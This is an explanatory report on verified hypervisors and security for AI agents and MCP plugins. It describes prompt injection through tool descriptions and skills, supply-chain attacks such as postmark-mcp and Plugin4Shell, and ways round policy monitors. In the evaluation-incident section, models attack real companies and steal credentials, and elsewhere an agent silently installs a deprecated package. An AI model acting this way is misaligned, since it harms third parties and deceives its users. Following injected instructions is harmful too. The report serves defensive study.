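Pages on ten popular websites took an average of 24% longer to load than with ordinary WebKit, with slowdowns ranging from 5% to 42%. Gmail and Facebook worked, but sites that needed cookies from several domains did not always work properly. The small gate took little effort to verify, but its strict rules made the browser less compatible with the web.

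### Verified parts of cloud hypervisors

Cloud companies face a similar problem when they run different customers' virtual machines on one computer. A hypervisor keeps the machines apart, but it also schedules them, moves them between computers and manages devices, which makes it too large to verify easily.

In 2021, researchers at Columbia University released SeKVM, a modified version of Linux's KVM hypervisor. They moved control of memory and processor state into a core of a few thousand lines of code. The rest of KVM and Linux still performs most of the hypervisor's functions but can no longer access the private data of virtual machines. The researchers used Coq to prove that the core protects the confidentiality and integrity of this data. Their proof covers multicore computers, which the seL4 proof does not. Most applications they tested ran within about 10% of their speed on ordinary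 KVM.

Columbia Engineering (2021) went too far when it announced that formal verification shows there are "no hidden security bugs to worry about". The untrusted part of the system can still refuse to run a virtual machine. It also carries disk and network traffic, so customers have to encrypt that traffic to keep it private.

Amazon uses a similar design commercially. Its Nitro Hypervisor used to both make decisions about virtual machines and enforce the isolation between them. On computers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor, a smaller program called the Nitro Isolation Engine now enforces isolation. If a bug makes the hypervisor request adding one customer's memory to another customer's machine, the hypervisor can't make the change itself, and the engine checks the request before acting.

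In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) announced about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in Isabelle. By June 2026, when the first Graviton5 computers became generally available, Amazon Science put the total at 330,000 lines in *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*. The proofs cover correctness, memory safety, confidentiality and integrity.

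The proofs don't yet cover the whole engine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report that they have verified the operations that manage virtual machines and control their power state, along with part of the code that handles memory faults. The management of PCI devices and virtual interrupts was still to be verified. The device code matters because a badly configured device might reach memory directly. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi also lists the Rust compiler and the hardware among the assumptions, whereas the seL4 team has checked the compiled code of some versions of its kernel.

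Nitro is a hypervisor with a partly verified core, though Saidi, an Amazon vice president, calls it the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. The partial verification is still a substantial achievement because the design aims to make isolation depend only on that core. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs, so they could check whether the theorems match the advertised guarantee.

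It is unclear how much the engine slows programs down. InfoQ (2026) reports that the database ClickHouse ran 36% faster on the new computers than on the previous generation, but the processor changed at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the engine's effect.

### Frameworks and drivers for seL4

Many developers who use seL4 directly now choose Microkit, a simpler framework than CAmkES. A developer writes one file that lists the programs, their shared memory and the channels between them, and Microkit builds the whole system from that file. Microkit suits devices whose set of programs stays fixed. In 2023, Mathieu Paturel, Isitha Subasinghe and Gernot Heiser reported an automated correctness proof for Microkit's small library. They also verified the translation from the developer's file into a formal description of each program's rights.

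LionsOS, an operating system for embedded devices, uses Microkit to divide services into small components. For example, a network driver only operates the network card, while another component shares the card among programs. The developers reported in early 2025 that LionsOS performed very well on network tests, even though its components constantly exchange messages. They designed it to be easier to verify but had not proved the whole system correct.

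Small drivers are also easier to verify, which is useful on hardware that can't limit where a device writes. C makes verification difficult because its rules are complicated and sometimes leave a program's behaviour undefined. Pancake is a simpler language for low-level code, with a compiler that its developers have proved correct. In *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), Junming Zhao and colleagues verified a fast driver for an Ethernet card. Their proof relies on their model of the card and on the tools that translated and checked the driver. If the card's manual is wrong, the model may be wrong too, and each new kind of device needs its own model.

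### Why few products work this way

These designs seem effective but are still uncommon. Fisher and colleagues give several reasons why companies avoid formal verification: it delays products, verified programs often have fewer features and run more slowly, and experts are scarce. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 of them.

Potts and colleagues reply that proof is cheaper than people think. They put the cost of seL4's proofs at $440 per line of code, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a system with a high-level security certificate but weaker evidence. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the $1,000 includes design and certification. Potts and his colleagues also came from the seL4 team and General Dynamics, which sold a related kernel.

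Their figures still show why the arrangement of the system matters. At $440 per line, proofs for a million lines would cost $440 million. If the designers could reduce the TCB to 30,000 lines, the proofs would cost about $13 million. That may be reasonable for an aircraft or a cloud service, but not for most phone apps.

The deployment figures can overstate the use of verified software. Potts and colleagues mention more than 2 billion devices, but those used earlier kernels without seL4's proof. InfoQ (2026) reported in January that over half of Amazon's new processor capacity used Graviton chips, but this included older generations without the Isolation Engine. DARPA (2025) says that HACMS tools have reached parts of government, defence and industry, but this doesn't show how widely they are used.

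Amazon is the strongest evidence that these designs can be used outside the laboratory. It controls both the hardware and the hypervisor, and can spread the cost over a huge number of customers. Few companies are in that position. Fisher and colleagues suggest that more companies would find verification worthwhile if they had to pay for the damage caused by bugs in their software.

Cheaper proofs wouldn't remove every obstacle. Klein and colleagues say their method becomes less useful if a system's structure changes while it runs, or if its security depends on many trusted components or very large ones. A drone's designers can decide in advance which programs it will run and which of them may communicate, but the owner of a general-purpose computer expects to install new programs and connect them at any time.

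## Since 2023: plugins and connectors for AI agents

The owner of an AI agent can add a new program in a minute, often by asking the agent to do it. OpenAI began letting outside developers write plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls the protocol the de facto standard for connecting AI services and warns that its use has spread faster than its security model has developed.

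### How an agent sends one message

A language model only produces text. The agent scaffolding does everything else: it is the ordinary software that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and carries out its calls. Suppose the company's mail agent gets its mail tool from an MCP server on an employee's laptop. It sends a message as follows:

1. The scaffolding reads a configuration file that names the server and the command for starting it. An installer may first download the server and the packages it depends on.
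2. The scaffolding asks the server what tools it has. The server returns a name, a plain-language description and a list of arguments for each one. The scaffolding shows these to the model along with the user's request.
3. The model writes a structured call that names the tool "send_email" and gives a recipient, a subject and a body.
4. The scaffolding reads the call and decides whether to go ahead. It may ask the user, or the user may already have given a standing approval.
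5. The scaffolding sends the call to the server. Since July 2026, each call has been a self-contained message with the tool's name, its arguments and some details about the calling program, as an example in Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* shows.
6. The server's code runs. It logs in to the mail service with the user's credentials and sends the message.
7. The server returns a result, and the scaffolding adds it to the text the model reads next.

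The last step opens the way to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in data the agent reads and the model follows it as an instruction. The other steps rely on components that users mostly assume to be correct:

| Component | What users assume about it |
|---|---|
| Tool description | It matches the code and contains no hidden instructions |
| MCP server | Its code has only the effects it declares |
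| Dependencies | They are the packages the server's developer tested |
| Installer | It installs the version that somebody reviewed |
| Permission prompt | It shows what will happen, and the approval covers nothing else |
| Sandbox | It limits the agent and its tools to what the owner intended |

The protocol enforces little of this. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification tells developers to treat every tool as arbitrary code and to distrust its description unless it comes from a trusted server. But users have no standard way to find out which servers are trustworthy. The project's *Security Best Practices* requires programs with one-click installation to show the user the exact command and get approval before running it. It only recommends a sandbox, so a local server may well run with all the privileges of the program that started it.

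### Code and instructions

An MCP server is code. A skill is a set of written instructions, for example on how the company wants its invoices handled, that the scaffolding loads into the text the model reads. Some skills also have scripts attached. A plugin can include both MCP servers and skills. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a common plugin format that OpenAI, Microsoft and three other companies published in August 2026.

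Servers are easier to monitor than skills. An observer can log each call to a server and each reply, but a log can show only that a skill was loaded, not which later actions it caused. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* takes this distinction from Noma Security, a company that sells protection for agents. The advantage is limited, because a log of calls would still miss the blind copy.

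A skill is also hard to verify. Its effect depends on the model and the rest of the conversation, so there is no program to prove correct. According to Vaughan, the academic paper *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* tested 2,826 malicious skill files. The attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Google's Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% on Qwen Code. These figures measure how often an agent obeys an installed malicious skill, not how many skills are malicious.

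### The description: a sound server with a bad neighbour

The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted MCP server for WhatsApp and a malicious one that had no access to WhatsApp. The malicious server's tool description contained instructions for the model, which followed them and used the trusted server to expose the user's messages. The malicious server had shown a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use.

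The WhatsApp server only carried out the agent's requests, so an audit of that server alone would have found nothing wrong. The harm came from the combination of servers. In a post about tool descriptions, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) observes that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session. Multiplying the probabilities that each of 20 adapters is sound therefore leaves out failures caused by combining them.

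The July 2026 specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026) no longer lets a server's list of tools vary from one connection to the next. A malicious server can ignore that rule, and an honest one can still change its tools in an update. The protocol's maintainers list changes to tools after approval among the security problems they have yet to solve.

### The publisher: postmark-mcp

Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, wrote an MCP server for its service. A software engineer with no connection to the company copied the code and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. In September 2025, version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every message to an address he controlled.

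Koi, the security company that found the line, says the tool had worked properly for 15 versions and become part of developers' daily routine. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, so developers had little time to come to depend on it. Google's security team confirmed in OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) that the package turned malicious in that version.

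Koi guessed that the package was exposing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% represented organisations actively using the tool, each with 10 to 50 emails a day. Paubox puts the total at 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared. A download may come from an automated system or from someone who never uses the tool, so the true number of exposed emails could be much lower.

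The engineer deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but that did not remove copies already installed. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not yet published its own server on npm, according to The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party*. It advised users to search their email logs, where the blind copies would appear.

Registries make this kind of impersonation easier when they do little to check who is publishing. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that researchers submitted a test entry to 11 MCP registries and nine accepted it. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* reports that unrelated accounts owned 23 plugins whose names began with a registry's official prefixes. The code in such a plugin may be harmless, but users can't tell from the name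 who will write the next version.

### The version pin: Plugin4Shell

A user who had stayed on version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would have avoided the extra line. Marketplaces for coding agents apply this idea by "pinning" a plugin to a reviewed version. The pin is a hash, a long number calculated from the version's contents, so any change to the code should produce a different number.

The security company AIR found that four agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, requested the pinned version of a plugin but did not check that they had received it. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* describes the flaw, which AIR named Plugin4Shell. In the first three agents, it came from how Git, the tool they used to fetch plugins, handles branch names. A branch is a label that a plugin's owner can move to new code.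 Under some conditions, the owner could supply that code while the pin still appeared intact. Gemini CLI had a different fault with the same result.

Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so a user who had installed a reviewed plugin could receive malicious code without doing anything. The attack on the first three agents needed a kind of branch name that GitHub refuses but some other hosts allow, so it depended on where the plugin's code was stored.

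AIR built working exploits for all four agents and reported the flaw to the vendors in June 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents. When the flaw became public, Microsoft had not fixed Copilot, and Google had retired Gemini CLI instead of fixing it, which left existing copies exposed. Because the flaw was in the agents, marketplaces could not fix it by reviewing plugins more carefully.

An attacker who takes over an existing plugin doesn't need to build a reputation first. AIR also reports that 925 skills in active use had been hijacked from their original maintainers and had reached 134,000 agents. Noma had argued that skills are hard to change silently because they are usually static files that people update by hand. Manual updates protect existing copies, but they don't protect someone who first downloads a skill after it has been hijacked.

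### The dependencies: one version, 15 sets of packages

Pinning a program to one release may not fix the versions of its dependencies. James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight examined an MCP server whose configuration pinned it to one exact release. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, according to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library.

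The server's developer had supplied a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package, but the program that launched the server did not use it. The program read a looser list of requirements and searched the public registry for packages that met it each time it rebuilt the server's environment. The server's own version number never changed.

Frequent rebuilding matters because attackers sometimes control a popular package for only minutes or hours. A machine that fetches new packages every couple of days has many more chances to install a bad release than one that does so twice a year. The servers on this workstation also had valuable access. In one week they made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall.

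Lagermann then froze five servers by installing each one once from its lock file and turning off update checks. Over two weeks the assistants started them 457 times, and the packages matched the original list every time. But frozen code doesn't receive security fixes. In one server, 40 packages were already older than the ones the launcher would have fetched that day. Somebody has to keep reviewing and updating the frozen list, much as the seL4 team has to update its proof when the kernel changes.

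Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched packages from a public registry at each launch, installation or build. In *The MCP package looked clean. The installed tree did not*, Bindfort reports on 31 server packages. A check of the packages alone found one known vulnerability, while a scan that included everything they installed produced 69 findings across 11 of the packages. Many of these may be harmless, because a server doesn't necessarily use the vulnerable part of a package.

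### The permission: approval for browsing

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project once offered a server that lets an agent operate a web browser through Puppeteer, a browser-control tool. The server was one of several examples for developers, and the project's *Security Policy* warns that these examples are not production-ready. The maintainers archived the server in May 2025.

Researchers at Glow Labs later found that a request to this server could start any program on the machine in place of the browser. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* explains that an attacker needs only a successful prompt injection. The user has approved web browsing, so the scaffolding allows any call to the browsing tool, including this one. As with the confused deputy, the server has authority that the request should not be able to use. The maintainers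 closed Glow's report because they no longer support the server. Nobody has reported a real attack.

People still install these abandoned servers, often because their agents choose them. Glow studied coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested one. In 98% of them, the agent appeared to have recalled the server's name from its training data, and in the rest the user had asked for it. Because the sample contains only such sessions, it can't show how often agents make this mistake. In one session, the agent looked up the package, read that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user.

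Approvals can also be too broad from the start. The NSA reports that users of GitHub's MCP server gave its tools access to all their repositories, public and private. A compromised tool could then copy private files into a public repository without exceeding its permissions. Many implementations also don't require new approval when a server's abilities change.

### The launch-command dispute

In April 2026 a dispute began over the command that starts an MCP server. When a server runs on the user's own machine, the client (the part of the scaffolding that handles MCP communication) launches it as a program and exchanges text with it through standard input and output, or stdio. Anthropic's official MCP libraries take the launch command from the product's settings and run it.

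OX Security's researchers found that MCP libraries run any command, even one that doesn't start an MCP server, and report an error only afterward. The company called this a critical flaw in the design of MCP. If a product lets outsiders influence the command, they can take over the machine. The researchers demonstrated this by running their own commands on six live services.

Anthropic replied that this was expected behaviour. It told OX that an attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change", according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that Anthropic issued no separate public statement, so most of what is publicly known about its position comes from OX.

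Anthropic's position has a good argument behind it, although the quoted reply doesn't include it. The function exists to launch programs, and rejecting commands that fail to start an MCP server would achieve little, because an attacker can write a malicious program that is also a working MCP server, as postmark-mcp was. The Model Context Protocol project's security policy similarly states that a malicious server can run any code once somebody starts it, and that stdio "is not a sandbox". Cantina, a security company that examined the libraries' code, adds that an attack needs a way for untrusted input to reach the command. The product's developers create that route, not the libraries.

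OX's preferred remedy was for the libraries to accept only commands from an approved list, but one of its own examples weakens the case for this. Flowise, a tool for building agents, already had such a list, and the researchers got around it in one step because an approved command could itself run other commands. A list would have to specify the whole command, including its arguments, to be much use.

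But several of OX's cases lacked the user approval that Anthropic relied on. LangFlow, another agent-building tool, let people enter a launch command without logging in, and OX Security found more than 915 copies of it open to the internet. On such a service, the attacker is the user, so asking the user for approval would not stop the attack. In the code editor Windsurf, a prompt injection could make the agent add a server to its own configuration file. The editor then ran the new command without showing the user the change or requiring another click.

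The MCP project had already adopted a consent rule. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) requires the client to display the full command and wait for approval. But the rule covers one-click installation, not an agent that edits the file itself, and Delimarsky acknowledges that users may approve malicious commands despite the warning. According to OX, Windsurf was the only editor or coding agent it tested that could be attacked without any action from the user. Anthropic's answer therefore fits most of those products better than it fits the web services.

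OX's headline figures, more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers, are weak evidence of the danger. A developer who writes a fixed command into a program downloads the same libraries but isn't exposed to this attack. The six live services and the list of vulnerable products are more convincing.

The launch function works as its designers intended, so calling it a bug is misleading. But the command is a trusted setting, and many developers evidently didn't recognise it as one. Like the signaller in Multics, the function was reasonably safe for the callers its designers had in mind and became dangerous when others used it elsewhere. OX also made a more modest suggestion, that developers should have to turn on an option labelled as unsafe before the libraries would run arbitrary commands. This wouldn't stop an attack by itself, but it would take little work and would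 probably have alerted some developers. Cantina recommends that products store complete commands for approved servers and let users choose only from that list, which would prevent an attacker from controlling the command.

### The isolation: tests connected to the internet

A sandbox can limit the damage when an agent or one of its tools misbehaves, but only if someone configures it correctly. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which the company's Claude models had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the machines connected without either company knowing.

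Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test environment. Those models had exploited an unknown software flaw, whereas Claude's way out was already open. A search of 141,006 test runs turned up three incidents:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of the company's data.
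- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, which installed packages in order to examine them. The model stole credentials from the scanner and used them to reach more of that company's systems.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

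The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as mainly an operational failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had disregarded strong evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly. In later experiments, clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5's behavior until the evidence was unambiguous.

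Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The sentence about having no internet access was only text for the models to read, and it may have made matters worse by giving them a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic says carefully checking every connection before the tests could have revealed the mistake. As with the address list behind "all-staff", a wrong setting broke the policy without an attacker altering any code.

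### How common are bad plugins?

The best general measurement is still the academic audit by Shi and colleagues, in which about one MCP tool in nine didn't match its description. But a mismatch may be a mistake, so the audit doesn't show how many tools are malicious.

Most other figures come from companies that sell security products and have an interest in alarming results. Noma checked hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills for eight kinds of risky ability, such as running arbitrary code. Of the servers that could communicate with the outside world, half also handled both sensitive data and untrusted input, a combination that is enough for an attacker to steal information through prompt injection. Noma counted abilities rather than faults, and a useful mail tool must have all three of these abilities.

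OX Security analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or malicious tool descriptions, while 16% ran code as soon as they were installed or loaded. Among flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or malicious descriptions, and none ran code on installation or loading. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would therefore miss many of these skills. The percentages cover only flagged components, so they don't measure how many plugins are dangerous overall.

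Two of OX's other findings show the limits of pinning. Of the flagged servers, 82% were already malicious in the first version OX saw, so a user who pinned that version would have kept the malicious code. OX may have missed earlier, clean versions of some of these servers. Also, 67% of the flagged servers ran on the publisher's own computers, so users had no copy to inspect or freeze, and the publisher could change the code between calls.

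## Since 2023: policy checks outside the model

When an agent can reach tools outside its job, the simplest safeguard is to list the permitted ones in its prompt. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested this with a registry of 507 tools and 200 requests that tempted an agent to use the wrong one. In one request, somebody claims to be the chief financial officer and tells an analytics agent to override its access controls and refund $5,000.

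With no guidance, three models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of the tasks. When the prompt named the permitted tools and forbade all others, the rate fell to 4% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37% for Qwen 2.5 7B. These figures may overstate the problem, because the test forced the models to call a tool. In a separate test that let them decline, Haiku made no call for 99% of the requests that its permitted tools couldn't satisfy. Newer and larger models may also do better.

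But even a low failure rate is a problem when an attacker can keep trying. If a model resists 99% of malicious emails and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Designers have therefore started to treat the model the way James Anderson treated users' programs in 1972. The model may request anything, and a reference monitor between the model and its tools decides which requests to carry out.

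### From two models to CaMeL

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the agent into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never sees emails, web pages or anything else an outsider could have written. A quarantined model reads that material but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them under placeholder names.

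To summarise an email, the privileged model requests the latest message, and the controller stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as $VAR2 and shows it to the user. Instructions hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but they never reach the privileged model, which controls the tools.

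Willison called his own solution "pretty bad", because it was complicated to build and one mistake could let untrusted text through to the privileged model. Two years later, he learned of another flaw from researchers at Google DeepMind. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model supplies the address. Whoever wrote the email can trick that model into returning a different address, and the controller will send the reminder there.

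The DeepMind researchers' own system, CaMeL, deals with this by tracking where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it would handle the request:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's words. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
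2. CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted, because an outsider may have written it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter gives the address the same label, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy for the mail tool, which allows only trusted recipients. If the address is on the user's list of known contacts, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

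The email can't add a step, such as forwarding the whole inbox, because the program existed before anyone read the email. It can still change the address, but an unknown address fails the check at step 4. CaMeL calls its labels "capabilities", but unlike Hardy's tokens, they record a value's source and who may read it.

The policy doesn't check whether a trusted address is the right one. If the email gives the address of another known contact, the reminder will go to the wrong person. CaMeL also doesn't inspect the code of the tools it calls, so the mail adapter with the extra line could still send its blind copies.

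### What CaMeL costs

The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as handling email and making payments while some of the data they read contains malicious instructions. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

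The loss can be much greater when an agent has to decide what to do as it goes along. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) cites a result from another benchmark, AgentDyn, in which CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives an example of why such tasks are hard. A website emails the user a one-time code, with instructions for entering it on a confirmation page. An agent that makes its whole plan before reading the email can't include those instructions.

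Li and colleagues also measured running time on a subset of tasks and reported an overhead of 12.95× for CaMeL and 1.63× for their own system. Both papers present rivals to CaMeL, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Somebody also has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and still finds such policies hard to think through, so he doubts that ordinary users will manage. If the policies are too strict, CaMeL will ask for approval so often that users start agreeing to everything.

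FIDES, another design from 2025, gives data separate labels for confidentiality and integrity. The confidentiality label limits who may see the data, and the integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced it. FIDES applies fixed rules to these labels as the agent runs. Sequeira and Iqbal object that every agent has to fit the same scheme of labels, which makes the design less flexible.

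Some loss of flexibility may be unavoidable. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. They recommend designs that prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks, and consider the added security worth this restriction.

### Checking calls from an ordinary agent

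Several designs from 2026 let the model plan as it goes and put the check in front of the tools. The simplest is Uppala's proxy, which sits between the agent and its MCP servers. Each tool in the registry has a tag such as "payments" or "analytics", and each agent has a signed token that specifies its role. When the agent requests the list of tools, the proxy returns only those whose tags suit the role. It checks the tag again when the agent calls a tool, in case the model has guessed the tool's name or found it in an injected instruction.

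Forbidden calls fell to 0% for all three models. This follows from the design, because the models couldn't choose tools that weren't shown to them. The proxy took about 1.5 milliseconds to process a typical request for the list of tools. But it controls only which tools an agent may use, so an agent that is allowed to use a mail tool can still email the wrong person. It also relies on correct tags. If somebody tags the refund tool "analytics", the proxy will offer it to the analytics agent.

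Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, check the contents of calls as well. They work at Redpanda Data, whose own production system uses the design. In their example, an agent has to summarise the issues of one engineering project, but its password opens many projects. The check works as follows:

1. The platform tells the proxy which agent is calling, so the agent can't claim to be another one.
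2. A connector translates the call into terms that the policy uses, such as "list the issues in this project".
3. The proxy applies two policies. The data's owner sets the most that any agent may do, and a policy for this particular agent can only reduce it. The call may go ahead, fail, or wait for somebody's approval.
4. The proxy can narrow the request before passing it on, for instance by limiting it to one project.
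5. When the answer comes back, the proxy removes forbidden records and fields before the model sees them.

Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials with four models on imitations of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. A trial failed if protected data reached the model or appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden action took effect. In the main comparison, 57.6% of trials failed without the policy check and 0.2% failed with it. The reduction was smaller, at 41.2 percentage points, when they gave each group of related trials equal weight.

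With the check, the agents fulfilled 60.9% of requests, down from 79.1%. But many of the requests fulfilled without the check had exposed something protected. The share of trials that were both useful and safe rose by 21.8 percentage points.

The remaining failures show how information can get past such a filter. In four trials, the model never received a protected value but worked it out exactly from other data and included it in its answer. In another, the agent learned something about hidden records from the number of rows returned. Like Rushby's censor, the proxy reduces leaks but doesn't stop them all.

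### Rules about where data came from

The proxies described so far mostly judge one call at a time. But an email to an outside address may be harmless if it summarises a public document and harmful if it includes a secret. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, a monitor that records what each action depends on. The user writes the policy in Datalog, a language for logical rules. One policy, slightly simplified, is:

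- *Deny(a)* if *ExternalSend(a)* and *Tainted(a)* and *HasSecret(a)*.
- *Tainted(e)* if *UntrustedInput(e)*, or if *e* depends on an event that is tainted.
- *HasSecret(e)* if *SensitiveInput(e)*, or if *e* depends on an event that has a secret.

Suppose an agent reads a vendor's document that contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to a stranger. The agent then reads a confidential file and tries to email the stranger. The email depends on both the document and the file, so it is tainted and contains a secret. FORGE blocks the email before it is sent, without having to recognise the hidden instruction as an attack.

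The second and third rules refer to themselves, so they also cover longer chains. If the agent had put the secret into a summary and passed the summary to another agent, that agent's email would still depend on the confidential file.

Palumbo and colleagues report that FORGE was as secure as information-flow control on AgentDojo and let agents complete substantially more tasks. They also state that the guarantee requires FORGE to intercept every action before it takes effect and to receive accurate facts about events and their dependencies. If a tool labels an outsider's document as internal, *UntrustedInput* will be false and the rule will allow the email. FORGE can also translate a policy from ordinary language into Datalog, but it would enforce a mistranslated policy as strictly as a correct one.

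A policy's rules must also refer to actions whose effects are clear. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that many browser agents act by clicking and typing. A rule about clicks at certain screen positions would be nearly useless, because the same click can do different things on different pages. ceLLMate therefore checks the messages that the browser sends to websites, because it is easier to tell from them what the agent is doing.

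### AgentKernel's three adapters

*AGENTKERNEL* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single layer that would control everything an agent does. The agent could reach the outside world only through three adapters, one each for the language model, tools and stored data. Behind them, AgentKernel would verify the agent's identity, label incoming text, track the origin of each item in memory and limit what tools can do.

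When several parties set permissions, the agent gets only what all of them allow:

*S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx*

Here *S_dev* is what the agent's developer permits, *S_ops* is what the operator permits, and *S_ctx* is what AgentKernel permits in the current situation. If an operator grants too much by mistake, the agent still can't exceed the developer's limit.

Unlike most of these designs, AgentKernel is designed to handle malicious tools. Before a tool runs, AgentKernel lists the files and network addresses the tool may use, and eBPF programs in the Linux kernel enforce the list. This would stop a mail adapter from connecting to an unknown server. It wouldn't necessarily stop the blind copy, because the adapter could send that through the mail server it is supposed to use.

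The guarantee depends on a non-bypass condition: the agent must have no other route to the model, the tools or the data. A password left in a configuration file or direct access to a database could provide one. Zou and colleagues write that the guarantee holds however AgentKernel is installed, because agents have no such access. But they also make the deployer responsible for ensuring this, so whether the guarantee holds depends on each installation.

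AgentKernel is best read as a detailed proposal, because the paper has no experimental evaluation and leaves formal proofs for later work. It compares AgentKernel with six existing systems, but the ratings are the paper's own.

### How Governed MCP lost its perfect score

In *Governed MCP*, Son (2026) argues that many existing safety tools lack the tamper-proofing that a reference monitor needs, because they are libraries inside the agent's own program. Other code in that program can skip the library, replace its functions or change its result from "refuse" to "allow".

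Son therefore put the check in the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. Agents run in a sandbox and can use tools only through the kernel. The kernel applies five sets of rules to each call and also has a language model judge whether the call is dangerous. If the model is unavailable, the kernel refuses every call, following the principle of fail-safe defaults.

The first version of the paper, in April 2026, reported that all 123 paths from the agent to the system passed through the check. Son withdrew that claim in a July revision. A new count found 59 paths, 43 of which went through the check. Six of the others could reach the system's resources without it. These six are system calls that programs can make directly to the kernel, such as "kv_set" and "send_msg", and Son plans to put them behind the check too.

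The original method could give a perfect score and still miss a gap like this. Son started with the 15 functions that the sandbox offered to agents and divided each one by argument type and kind of error, which gave about eight paths per function. A counter in the check confirmed that each path triggered the check once. A route that used none of the 15 functions could never appear in the results, however many variations the test included.

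A better search starts from the effects and works backward:

1. List every piece of code that can change or reveal something the policy covers, such as code that writes to the disk or sends a message.
2. For each one, find all the code that calls it, then whatever calls that code, until the search reaches the places where an agent can enter.
3. Confirm that every route passes through the check before it reaches the effect.
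4. Run the system with one counter at the check and another at each effect. An effect with no matching check has come through an unguarded path.

Even this search can miss something. The list in step 1 may be incomplete, and the counters in step 4 reveal only the routes that the test uses, so an attacker may find others.

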